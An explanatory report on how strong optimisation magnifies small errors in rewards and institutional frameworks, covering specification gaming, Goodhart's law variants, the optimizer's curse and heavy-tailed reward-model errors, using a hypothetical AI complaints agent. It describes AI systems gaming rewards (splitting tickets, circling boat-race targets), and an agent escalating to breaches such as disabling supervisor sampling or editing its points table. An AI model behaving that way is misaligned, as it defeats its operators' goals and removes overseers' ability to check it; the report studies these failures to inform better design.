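# How strong optimisation magnifies small errors in the design of institutions and environments

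## What does it mean to align a system through its environment?

Alignment by environment means trying to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave well by designing its surroundings instead of its values. Designers choose rules, rewards, penalties, monitoring and technical limits so that serving human purposes is the system's best option, whatever its goals are. Contracts, markets and criminal law have long worked on people in much the same way, by changing which actions benefit them. The known weakness of this method is that every such design differs somewhere from what its makers intended, and a system that searches hard through its options may find that difference and exploit it.

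### A complaints desk

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' complaints. The agent can send messages, grant refunds of up to £50, and open and close tickets in the complaints software. It earns one point for each ticket it closes that the customer does not reopen within seven days. A supervisor reads one in every hundred closed tickets and deducts points for rude or false replies. The agent has no access to the table where the software stores the points.

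All of this is the *framework*, the designed surroundings of a system. The *intended outcome* is what the retailer wants, which is for customers' problems to get fixed, whether or not any part of the framework expresses it. Fixed problems are hard to count, so the framework rewards a countable stand-in, or *proxy*, which here is tickets that stay closed for a week.

Most of the time the proxy and the intended outcome agree. They differ where there is a *design error*, a place where the framework rewards or permits something its designers did not intend. Suppose the software lets the agent open a new ticket for each sentence of a complaint, so that one late parcel can earn five points. Splitting complaints this way is an *exploit*, a course of action that takes advantage of a design error while staying within the framework as written. Sending every customer a polite message asking them to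 wait ten days for news is also an exploit, because seven days of silence count as success. In that case the design error is in a written rule, so it is a *loophole*. If the retailer responds to ticket splitting by awarding points for only one ticket per order, that change is a *patch*.

A *breach* is an action that breaks through or disables the framework. The agent would commit a breach if it stole a password and edited the points table, or if it switched off the supervisor's sampling. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with a real breach from July 2026, in which OpenAI test agents that should have worked in isolation joined an intrusion into another company's systems. Most cases are clearly either an exploit or a breach, but some are harder to classify, such as editing the points table when the retailer forgot to lock it.

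Much of the technical literature uses the word "specification" for similar ideas. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three kinds: the ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves in use. Their office example applies the distinction to people. Managers want staff to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session, which staff sit through but mostly ignore. The managers may not notice the gap between what they wanted and what they required until they see how staff behave.

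### Shaping values and shaping surroundings

A retailer worried about split tickets could train the agent until it cares about customers or reliably acts as if it did, or it could change how the desk is set up. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes this distinction between "motivation selection", which shapes what a system wants, and "capability control", which limits what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the book, lists the forms of capability control. They include boxing, which minimises contact with the outside world, stunting, which restricts a system's abilities or information, tripwires, which shut the system down if it crosses some boundary, and what Bostrom calls incentive methods, which arrange the environment so that cooperation is in the AI's own interest. All of these are parts of a framework as this report uses the term.

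The case for aligning a system through its environment rests on an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, relayed in the same summary, that we trust our neighbours because common institutions keep the peace, not because we have checked that they share our values. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the mechanism as redirection: a property right leaves people as greedy as before but makes theft a worse option than trade. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents. They argue that training can leave a system with goals that its developers did not choose and cannot see, so researchers should also ask "which environments make compliant policies the best response across contexts". They offer this as a complement to training, not a replacement.

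The drawback of aligning a system through its environment is that the environment has to be more exact the less the designer can rely on the system's values. An agent that cared about customers would not split tickets, even after noticing that splitting them is rewarded. Without that care, an agent has no reason to hold back, so whether it splits tickets depends on whether the framework handles ticket-splitting correctly.

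A "framework" here can be the rules of a market for traders, a tax code for taxpayers, or a sandbox (a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach) for the program inside it. Training rewards also count, although they may look like a way of shaping values. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself towards actions that earn more. The reward is part of the program's designed surroundings during training, and the program's later habits are the result. A flaw in the reward is therefore an error in a framework first, and may later become a lasting disposition of the trained system.

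### Why design errors are routine

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on the economics of contracts to argue that a more careful designer usually would not have avoided a design error. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long held that nobody can routinely write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

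Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that most of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to AI rewards. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and thinking of more of them takes time and money. Contracts also cannot depend on things that are impossible to observe or verify, even when those things matter. Similarly, engineers do not yet know how to implement some rewards in AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Courts and customs help people cope with incomplete contracts by filling the gaps, but an AI system that acts on its reward as written has no such supplement unless someone builds one.

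In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle round the same few blocks instead of finishing the race. Researchers also use the term *reward hacking* when a trained system scores well on its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

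Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification. In one of their cases, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics had a bug. A better-worded reward might not have fixed the error, which was in the robot's environment. They suggest that a system for directing road traffic could go wrong in the same way if its designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes. Designers seldom write down such assumptions, because they tend to be about details that never occurred to them.

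### Measuring how hard a system searches

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a strong algorithm may find a design flaw that a weak one misses, so the weak one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Whether a design error does harm therefore depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard someone or something searches, or selects, among options for a high score. Researchers measure it in three main ways.

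The simplest measure of optimisation pressure is the number of candidates tried. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the top-rated one. Raising n from 10 to 1,000 increases the pressure without changing the model. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the natural measure is the number of training steps, each of which shifts its behaviour slightly towards what scored well.

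The third measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is how far a system's policy has moved from where it started. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing what to do, expressed as the probability it gives to each possible action. For each action, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the new policy produces each action. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to actions that used to be rare. (Strictly, it is not a distance, because swapping the two policies changes the answer.) If the complaints agent at first split tickets in one conversation out of 1,000, and after training did so in every conversation but otherwise behaved as it always had when splitting tickets, the divergence would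 be the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats.

The measures are related, but not in a fixed proportion. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an exact formula for best-of-n sampling:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 candidates this gives about 5.9 nats and with 60,000 about 10, so sixty times as many candidates add only about 4 nats. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as long as nothing restrained it. They therefore warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising any score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Within a single method the measure works well, and it remains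 standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define optimisation effort as a "divergence budget", a cap on KL from a reference policy.

For human institutions, the nearest equivalents to a KL divergence are probably the number of people looking for a flaw and how much they stand to gain from finding it, since nobody can compute the divergence itself for taxpayers and their advisers.

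### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The adage runs together several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, and the complaints desk can illustrate each:

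- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. The agent with the most closed tickets last month was partly lucky in its customers.
- *Extremal*: very high scores lie in regions where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. An agent that closes a ticket every second is probably not doing what a good clerk does, only faster.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. The retailer hides the "reopen" button, and fewer tickets reopen.
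- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link. The complaints agent wants points and splits the tickets.

The variants often occur together, but some cause more trouble than others. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable wherever a proxy is inexact, but a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can adjust for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once the search moves beyond familiar cases, and those cases may give no warning of the change.

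Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes a case that bears directly on alignment by environment. In a story about colonial India, which they treat as possibly legendary, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras for the money. The breeders did not oppose the policy's aim, but the reward gave them a reason to raise the count of dead snakes in a way the authorities had not considered. Any framework that works through incentives runs the same risk.

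### Optimisers and adversaries

An optimiser need not be adversarial in the sense of wanting the framework to fail. Some users are, such as a fraudster who studies a retailer's refund rules in order to beat them, but an optimiser in the plain sense only ranks options by score and moves towards the top. Best-of-n sampling amounts to sorting a list, yet *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that it too can choose answers that the scoring program overrates. The paper compares this to an auction in which the winning bidder is typically the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

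A fraudster and an optimiser can both find the same exploitable design error, which is an option whose score exceeds its true value. The fraudster looks for such errors deliberately. The optimiser reaches them because they score well, and the score alone does not distinguish points earned by fixing a problem from points earned by splitting a ticket. Rudner and Toner give the example of a dolphin at a marine park in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. It began hiding litter in a corner of the pool and tearing off small pieces, each of which earned a fish. They also mention a noughts-and-crosses program that evolved, without anyone planning it, to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

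The difference between an optimiser and an adversary still matters for a designer, because an optimiser finds only the flaws that raise its score and that its search reaches, whereas an adversary can also use flaws that bring no immediate gain, hide what it is doing, and wait for a good moment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a related distinction between AI systems. They call a system "weakly strategic" when it does well by its own reward function in ways that reduce human value, which can happen wherever the two diverge, and "strongly strategic" when it might rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. Weakly strategic behaviour corresponds roughly to exploits, and strongly strategic behaviour to breaches. A capable enough optimiser may move from exploits to breaches without any change in its objective, if disabling the supervisor gives it the highest score.

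### How wrong is too wrong?

Every framework contains errors, so what matters is how large they are, and their size can be measured in more than one way. Suppose that over a year of ordinary complaints, the points and the fixed problems disagree in two cases out of a thousand. The *average error*, the mean gap between proxy and true value over the options that would ordinarily arise, may then be very small. The *uniform error*, the largest gap over all the options the system could reach, may still be enormous, because the system could always have split tickets, even though no human clerk had ever tried it. Trials on ordinary cases measure the average error but reveal almost nothing about the uniform error, while a search for points leads towards the gaps that earn the most points. How large can a framework's errors be before a strong optimiser makes it fail?

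## Why does a harder search make a small error matter more?

An error does more damage the more often a system acts on it, and a search can make the system act on it more often. If an option outscores the others, the system can pick it nearly every time, even if it would come up only once in 10,000 ordinary cases. Scott Garrabrant's short essay *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) uses this argument to explain why AI alignment might need a mathematician's standard of precision. The argument applies to anyone who lists many options and takes the top-scoring one, as well as to an adversary looking for a flaw.

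### Selection makes rare things common

Garrabrant's first example starts with a million numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked at random has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of the million almost certainly exceeds it. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of a number being above 4 or below -4.)

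In his second example, a mistake of 0.002 in the target makes almost no difference to a weak search but reverses the outcome of a strong one. One search draws numbers evenly from between 0 and 1 and picks the one farthest from 0.499. Another does the same with 0.501. With ten numbers, the pick is the highest number about 51% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. With a million numbers, the pick is almost certainly close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, because 1 is slightly farther from 0.499 than 0 is, and 0 is slightly farther from 0.501. Ten draws usually miss the ends of the range by far more than that slight difference, but a million draws come within about a millionth of each end, so the difference decides the result.

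Garrabrant contrasts scientists, who are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, with mathematicians, who are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The scientist's skill is usually enough when nobody is optimising hard, but he argues that under strong optimisation, getting even a roughly right result may take the mathematician's. He asks for a deep formal understanding of how an AI system works, like the one engineers have of rockets, rather than certainty that the system is safe, which he calls "an impossibly high standard".

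### One flawed option in 10,000

Suppose a system chooses among randomly generated options. For almost all of them, the proxy score equals the true value, and both follow a standard normal distribution. But one option in 10,000 has a proxy score of +10 and a true value of −10. The proxy is off by 20 on that option, but it looks almost perfect when judged by its average error, which is only 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.002.

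The system draws n options and takes the one with the highest score. An ordinary option practically never scores 10, so a flawed option wins whenever the batch contains one. The chance of that is

p = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

Otherwise the system gets the best of n ordinary options, whose average value we can call m. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for m, which is (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. The expected true value of the system's choice is then

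(1 − p) × m − 10p

| Options searched (n) | Chance of choosing a flawed option | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 2.5% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

The true value rises at first, peaks at about 2.5 when the system searches around 250 options, and then falls. Just past 3,000 options it drops below zero, and picking at random would do better. It falls because searching more options raises the chance of a flawed choice faster than it improves the best ordinary option. Going from 100 options to 1,000 raises the best ordinary value only from 2.5 to 3.2, but it makes a flawed choice almost ten times as likely.

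The decline is easy to overlook because the proxy score keeps rising as the search gets harder. Even someone who checks the true values may be reassured at first, since nine in ten choices are still excellent when the search covers 1,000 options.

Khalaf and colleagues set up something close to this with a real language model. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n increased, the true reward of the selected answer rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as a common trend in best-of-n sampling.

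However, pushing hard on a proxy need not eventually make things worse. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes the claim that it will from the claim that maximising a proxy does less for the true goal than maximising the goal itself. People often confuse the two, but only the second is true by definition.

A search amplifies errors that raise an option to the top of the ranking and filters out most others. In the worked example, if the flawed option had a proxy score of −10 and a true value of +10, the system would only miss a rare good option. If it had a proxy score of +1, the chance of choosing it would never get above roughly 1 in 4,000, and a harder search would make it less likely, because ordinary options would soon outscore it.

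### Why a test of 100 options misses the flaw

Suppose the designers draw 100 options at random and compare the proxy with the true value of each. There is a 99% chance that all 100 are ordinary, in which case the proxy matches the true value every time. From 100 matches, the designers can conclude with 95% confidence only that flawed options make up less than about 3% of the total, a limit 300 times their real share. They would have to check about 30,000 options to have a 95% chance of seeing even one flawed option.

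*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this problem for language models, which developers test on far fewer queries than users later send. Its method measures how quickly the worst results get worse as the sample grows, and extrapolates. When it used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such a method needs the small sample to contain milder versions of the failure. In the worked example, ordinary options show no gap at all, so the method would probably give no warning.

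The designers would do better to include the search in the test. In each trial, they could let the system search 10,000 options and then examine only the one it picks. Three such trials would catch the flaw about 95% of the time. The system must generate 30,000 options, but people need to check only three. This result holds only for searches about as hard as those in the test. A system that later searches ten times as many options may find a flaw that the trials never reached.

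### Overestimated options win

In the worked example, a single freak option causes all the error, but ordinary noise in the estimates can also cause errors of this kind. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They imagine a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate, when each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In their simplest case, which also appears in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With ten options, the average disappointment rises to 1.54.

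The general proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best option then tends to win on merit. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation was faulty. With three options one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 in their correction (2007), up from 0.22 in the original paper. Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share their errors, because errors distort the choice only when they affect some options and not others. If a retailer overvalues every possible reply to a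 complaint by the same amount, the ranking does not change and selection adds no further bias.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic but does not necessarily make the choice wrong. If the options look equally promising beforehand and every estimate is equally noisy, picking the option with the highest estimate is still the best anyone can do. The choice goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2. The other five lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time.

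Something similar happens when language models answer questions that have a checkable answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, using several reward models (programs that score answers). In the cases they summarise, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Where they did, the top-scoring answer tends to be correct when there are few candidates but wrong when there are enough of them, because a wider spread produces more extreme scores.

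If both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ and standard deviations σ for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers, then the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²]

With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.3 between the standard deviations, this gives about 260 candidates. If the gap between the standard deviations is 0.2 instead, it gives about 270,000. A modest improvement in the scoring of wrong answers can therefore allow a search through far more candidates before accuracy starts to fall, but someone who misjudges the spread slightly will have little idea when that fall begins. Yano and colleagues offer the formula only as a first approximation of where accuracy peaks.

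### The search leaves the conditions that anyone checked

A proxy can also fail without any noise. Suppose the retailer awards the complaints agent one point for each follow-up message it sends a customer, because customers who hear back are happier. Let the true value of m messages be m − m²/10. Clerks have always sent one or two, and in that range the points overstate the value by at most 0.4. The true value peaks at five messages. An agent that sends 20 messages earns 20 points, but their true value to the customer is −20.

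Checking more cases from the old range would not have helped much, because the formula "one point per message" is nearly right there. Manheim and Garrabrant divide failures of this kind into two sorts. In one, the designer's model is too simple, and the terms it omits are small in familiar conditions but large elsewhere, as with the messages. In the other, the relationship changes at some boundary. Their example is an instrument for measuring wind speed that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed for. Anyone who relied on it to predict storm damage would underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

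### Whatever the framework leaves out gets sacrificed

A framework may reward something good and measure it correctly, yet still do harm by leaving something else out. Suppose the agent has ten minutes for each complaint, to divide between replying and checking that the refund is right. The value to the customer is the minutes spent replying multiplied by the minutes spent checking, but the framework rewards only replying. If the agent starts with two minutes of replying and eight of checking, the value is 16. Moving time to replying raises the value to 25 at an even split. After that the value falls, reaching zero when the agent spends all ten minutes replying.

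This produces the same rise and fall as the table above, but without chance or a rare option. A little optimisation helps because the agent was spending too little time on replies. After that, it can raise its score further only by taking minutes away from checking, and the framework gives it no reason to stop. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Every framework leaves something out, but an omission does harm only if the agent can gain by sacrificing what was left out.

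### Small gains add up when an agent repeats them

A design error can also be too small for anyone to bother with. Suppose the refund software rounds up, so each refund pays half a penny too much. Over 2,000 refunds a year, this costs the retailer £10. An agent that profits from the rounding and can issue 10 million tiny refunds would take £50,000.

Whether the error matters depends on how much it costs to exploit once. If each refund takes a clerk a minute, nobody will file one for half a penny. If software files them for 0.1p each, every refund makes a profit of 0.4p, and the total grows in proportion to the number of refunds until something stops it. Automation can therefore turn a harmless error into an expensive one without changing the rules. Borrowing can do the same, and people have made money in both ways. A trader who finds a price that is wrong by 0.01% makes £1 on £10,000 of savings,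 but £100,000 on a borrowed £1 billion, before interest.

Repetition makes the average error a poor guide for a different reason than selection does. The designers may have measured the gap on each refund correctly, but they multiplied it by the number of refunds people used to make.

### An opponent is not necessary, but makes things worse

None of these four mechanisms needs an intelligent opponent. Sorting a list of options by estimated value is enough to select overestimated ones, and a simple program that keeps raising one number can push a system into unfamiliar conditions or use up whatever its score leaves out. Once someone or something has found the gain, a loop can repeat it.

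An opponent can do even more damage, because it can plan around the selection it knows someone else will apply. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that ties its own interests to an irrelevant factor in the regulator's metric. When the regulator selects for high scores, it also selects for that factor, and so promotes the agent's goal. Suppose a fraudster learns that the complaints agent favours refunds because customers who receive one rarely reopen a ticket. He only has to submit claims that a quick refund would settle. The complaints agent's search for closed tickets will then send him money, even though it is not trying to help him.

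## When does the loss stay small, and when does it grow without limit?

A hard search does little harm if the framework's errors are small on every option the system can reach. Write V for an option's true value and U for its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then:

- V(a) ≥ U(a) − e, because the proxy overrates a by at most e.
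- U(a) ≥ U(b), because a has the highest score.
- U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because the proxy underrates b by at most e.

Together these give V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2e. A system that maximises the proxy therefore does at most 2e worse than the best available option, however many options it searches. If the retailer's points differ from the true value of each way of handling a complaint by at most 50p, the top-scoring way is worth at most £1 less than the best.

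The proof requires overrating to be small for every option, since any overrated option might be chosen, but underrating has to be small only for the best one. A framework can therefore undervalue many other good actions with little loss, as long as it never greatly overvalues a bad one. The error e is also the total over the whole course of action. If an agent can issue 10 million refunds, each half a penny too large, e is £50,000.

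### A small average error guarantees nothing

The 2e bound uses the uniform error. A small average error gives no such protection, as the flawed option in 10,000 showed. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how general the problem is. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its values disagree with human values in no more than a set share of possible states of the world, then let it optimise with ever more power. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if, in the limit, every way of optimising for them reduces human value to its lowest possible level.

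In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, one for each of two trains. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0. Any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings will pass this agent, which then crashes the trains. If people regard no state as perfect, only a test that demands complete agreement can rule out catastrophic values. With 20 switches there are just over a million settings, so even a test that tolerates disagreement on one in a million is too loose.

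When states vary continuously, no error tolerance above zero is strict enough to keep the loss small. Cross and colleagues take the human value function and add a spike at its worst point. The spike is so thin that random sampling almost never lands on it, but a strong enough optimiser still ends up there.

These results show that catastrophic values can pass the test, but not that they are likely to. Cross and colleagues say the values they built with the spike are not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human ones. Calculating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each set of values, which their model does not specify.

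### Errors that follow a bell curve

Errors may also vary at random from option to option. Suppose the proxy is U = V + X, where the true value V and the error X are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among options with score u, the average true value is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 1, half of any high score is real. The best of 1,000 options then scores about 4.6 on average and has a true value of 2.3. The best of a million scores 6.9 and has a true value of 3.4.

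With a perfect proxy, the search would have found options worth 3.2 and 4.9. The loss therefore grows from about 0.9 to 1.4 and has no upper limit, but the outcome keeps improving. Even when the errors are three times as widely spread as the true values, so that only a tenth of a high score reflects true value, searching harder still improves the outcome.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the formula to errors that are correlated with true value. If c is the covariance between them, which is negative when the proxy tends to underrate good options and overrate bad ones, the real share of a very high score becomes

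(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

They prove this for cases where true value varies more than the error does, and in those cases the share is always positive. If the error varies more, a strongly negative c can make the share negative, so searching harder does harm. But the proxy and the true value are then negatively correlated from the start, which an ordinary test would probably reveal.

### Errors with heavy tails

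Random errors become more dangerous when their distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. An option could score about 20 because its true value is about 20 or because its error is. The probability of a true value above 20 is roughly 3 in 10⁸⁹, while the probability of an error above 20 is 1 in 8,000, so the high score is almost certainly due to error. Since the error is independent of true value, the option is probably no better than one picked at random.

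Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. As the score threshold t rises,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

so selecting only the highest scores gives the same average true value as not selecting at all. The proof needs four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
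- V has a sufficiently thinner tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the system ends up no worse than if it had not optimised. They also prove that the true value of the selected options instead grows without limit if true value has no upper limit, the error is independent of true value, and the error's tail is thinner than any exponential.

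*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies several pairs of distributions and distinguishes two forms of the law. In the weak form, pushing the proxy further eventually becomes useless. In the strong form, it becomes harmful, because the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. The table gives the paper's results for independent errors. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution like the 1/x³ example.

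| True value | Error | What happens to true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though the proxy slowly becomes less informative |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
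| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Eventually falls |

In the third case, raising the threshold does harm because it favours the worst of the options that pass. An option with low true value needs a larger error to pass than a good one does. Under a power law, errors that exceed a larger minimum also tend to exceed it by more, so the worst options that pass have the highest scores on average.

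A proxy can become counterproductive even when it correlates closely with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with power-law errors, this can happen to a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 once someone selects more strictly than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors allow much stricter selection. If the errors are a tenth as widely spread as the true values, the proxy stays informative until selection reaches roughly the top 2 in 10²² options.

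### Why a KL penalty does not help

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program trained to predict people's ratings supplies the reward. Because the predictions contain errors, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will also stay where the reward is accurate.

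Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy. For any target reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, they take all outcomes with a reward above some large t and raise their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Since each is worth at least t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

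(c/t) × log(1 / P(U > t))

which shrinks towards zero as t grows, because in a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so rewards above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the reward followed a standard normal distribution, raising its average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

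The new policy behaves as before in at least 999 cases out of 1,000, so average true value hardly changes if true value is light-tailed. This shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow in ordinary training with a penalty, and that true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, because a policy that already exploits an error can raise its reward by exploiting it more severely instead of more often.

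They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. The rewards roughly followed a bell curve when one model scored 30,000 random strings of text and the other scored 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. A test of the second model on random strings was ambiguous. A program that searched for strings the second model would overrate found only small gains, from strings the chatbot would almost never produce. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chatbot's normal output. These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

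### Errors that depend on true value

The theorems guarantee safety only when errors are both light-tailed and independent of true value. Gao and colleagues found that true performance eventually fell as they optimised harder against their reward models. Independent, light-tailed errors would not cause this fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on true value, although they cannot rule out heavy tails.

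Stricter selection on a proxy can bring only a limited gain in true value, even when the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only their scores have large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1, whereas it would grow without limit if the proxy had no errors.

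El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the true value of the chosen option falls without limit as optimisation strengthens. The errors in the score have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but their tails are thicker for worse options. Extremely high scores therefore come from extremely bad options. A designer who measured only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect this difference between good and bad options.

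Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence between error and true value can reverse the usual effect of heavy tails. In their example, true value is never negative and averages 1 before selection, and large errors tend to occur where true value is low. The errors follow a power law with exponent b, where a larger b means a thinner tail. If the smallest error is 1, the average true value among options scoring above a high threshold m is roughly 1/mᵇ⁻¹. At a threshold of 10, that is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5, so the thinner tail does more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a strong Goodhart effect, meaning that true value falls to its minimum.

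### What happens to features the proxy leaves out

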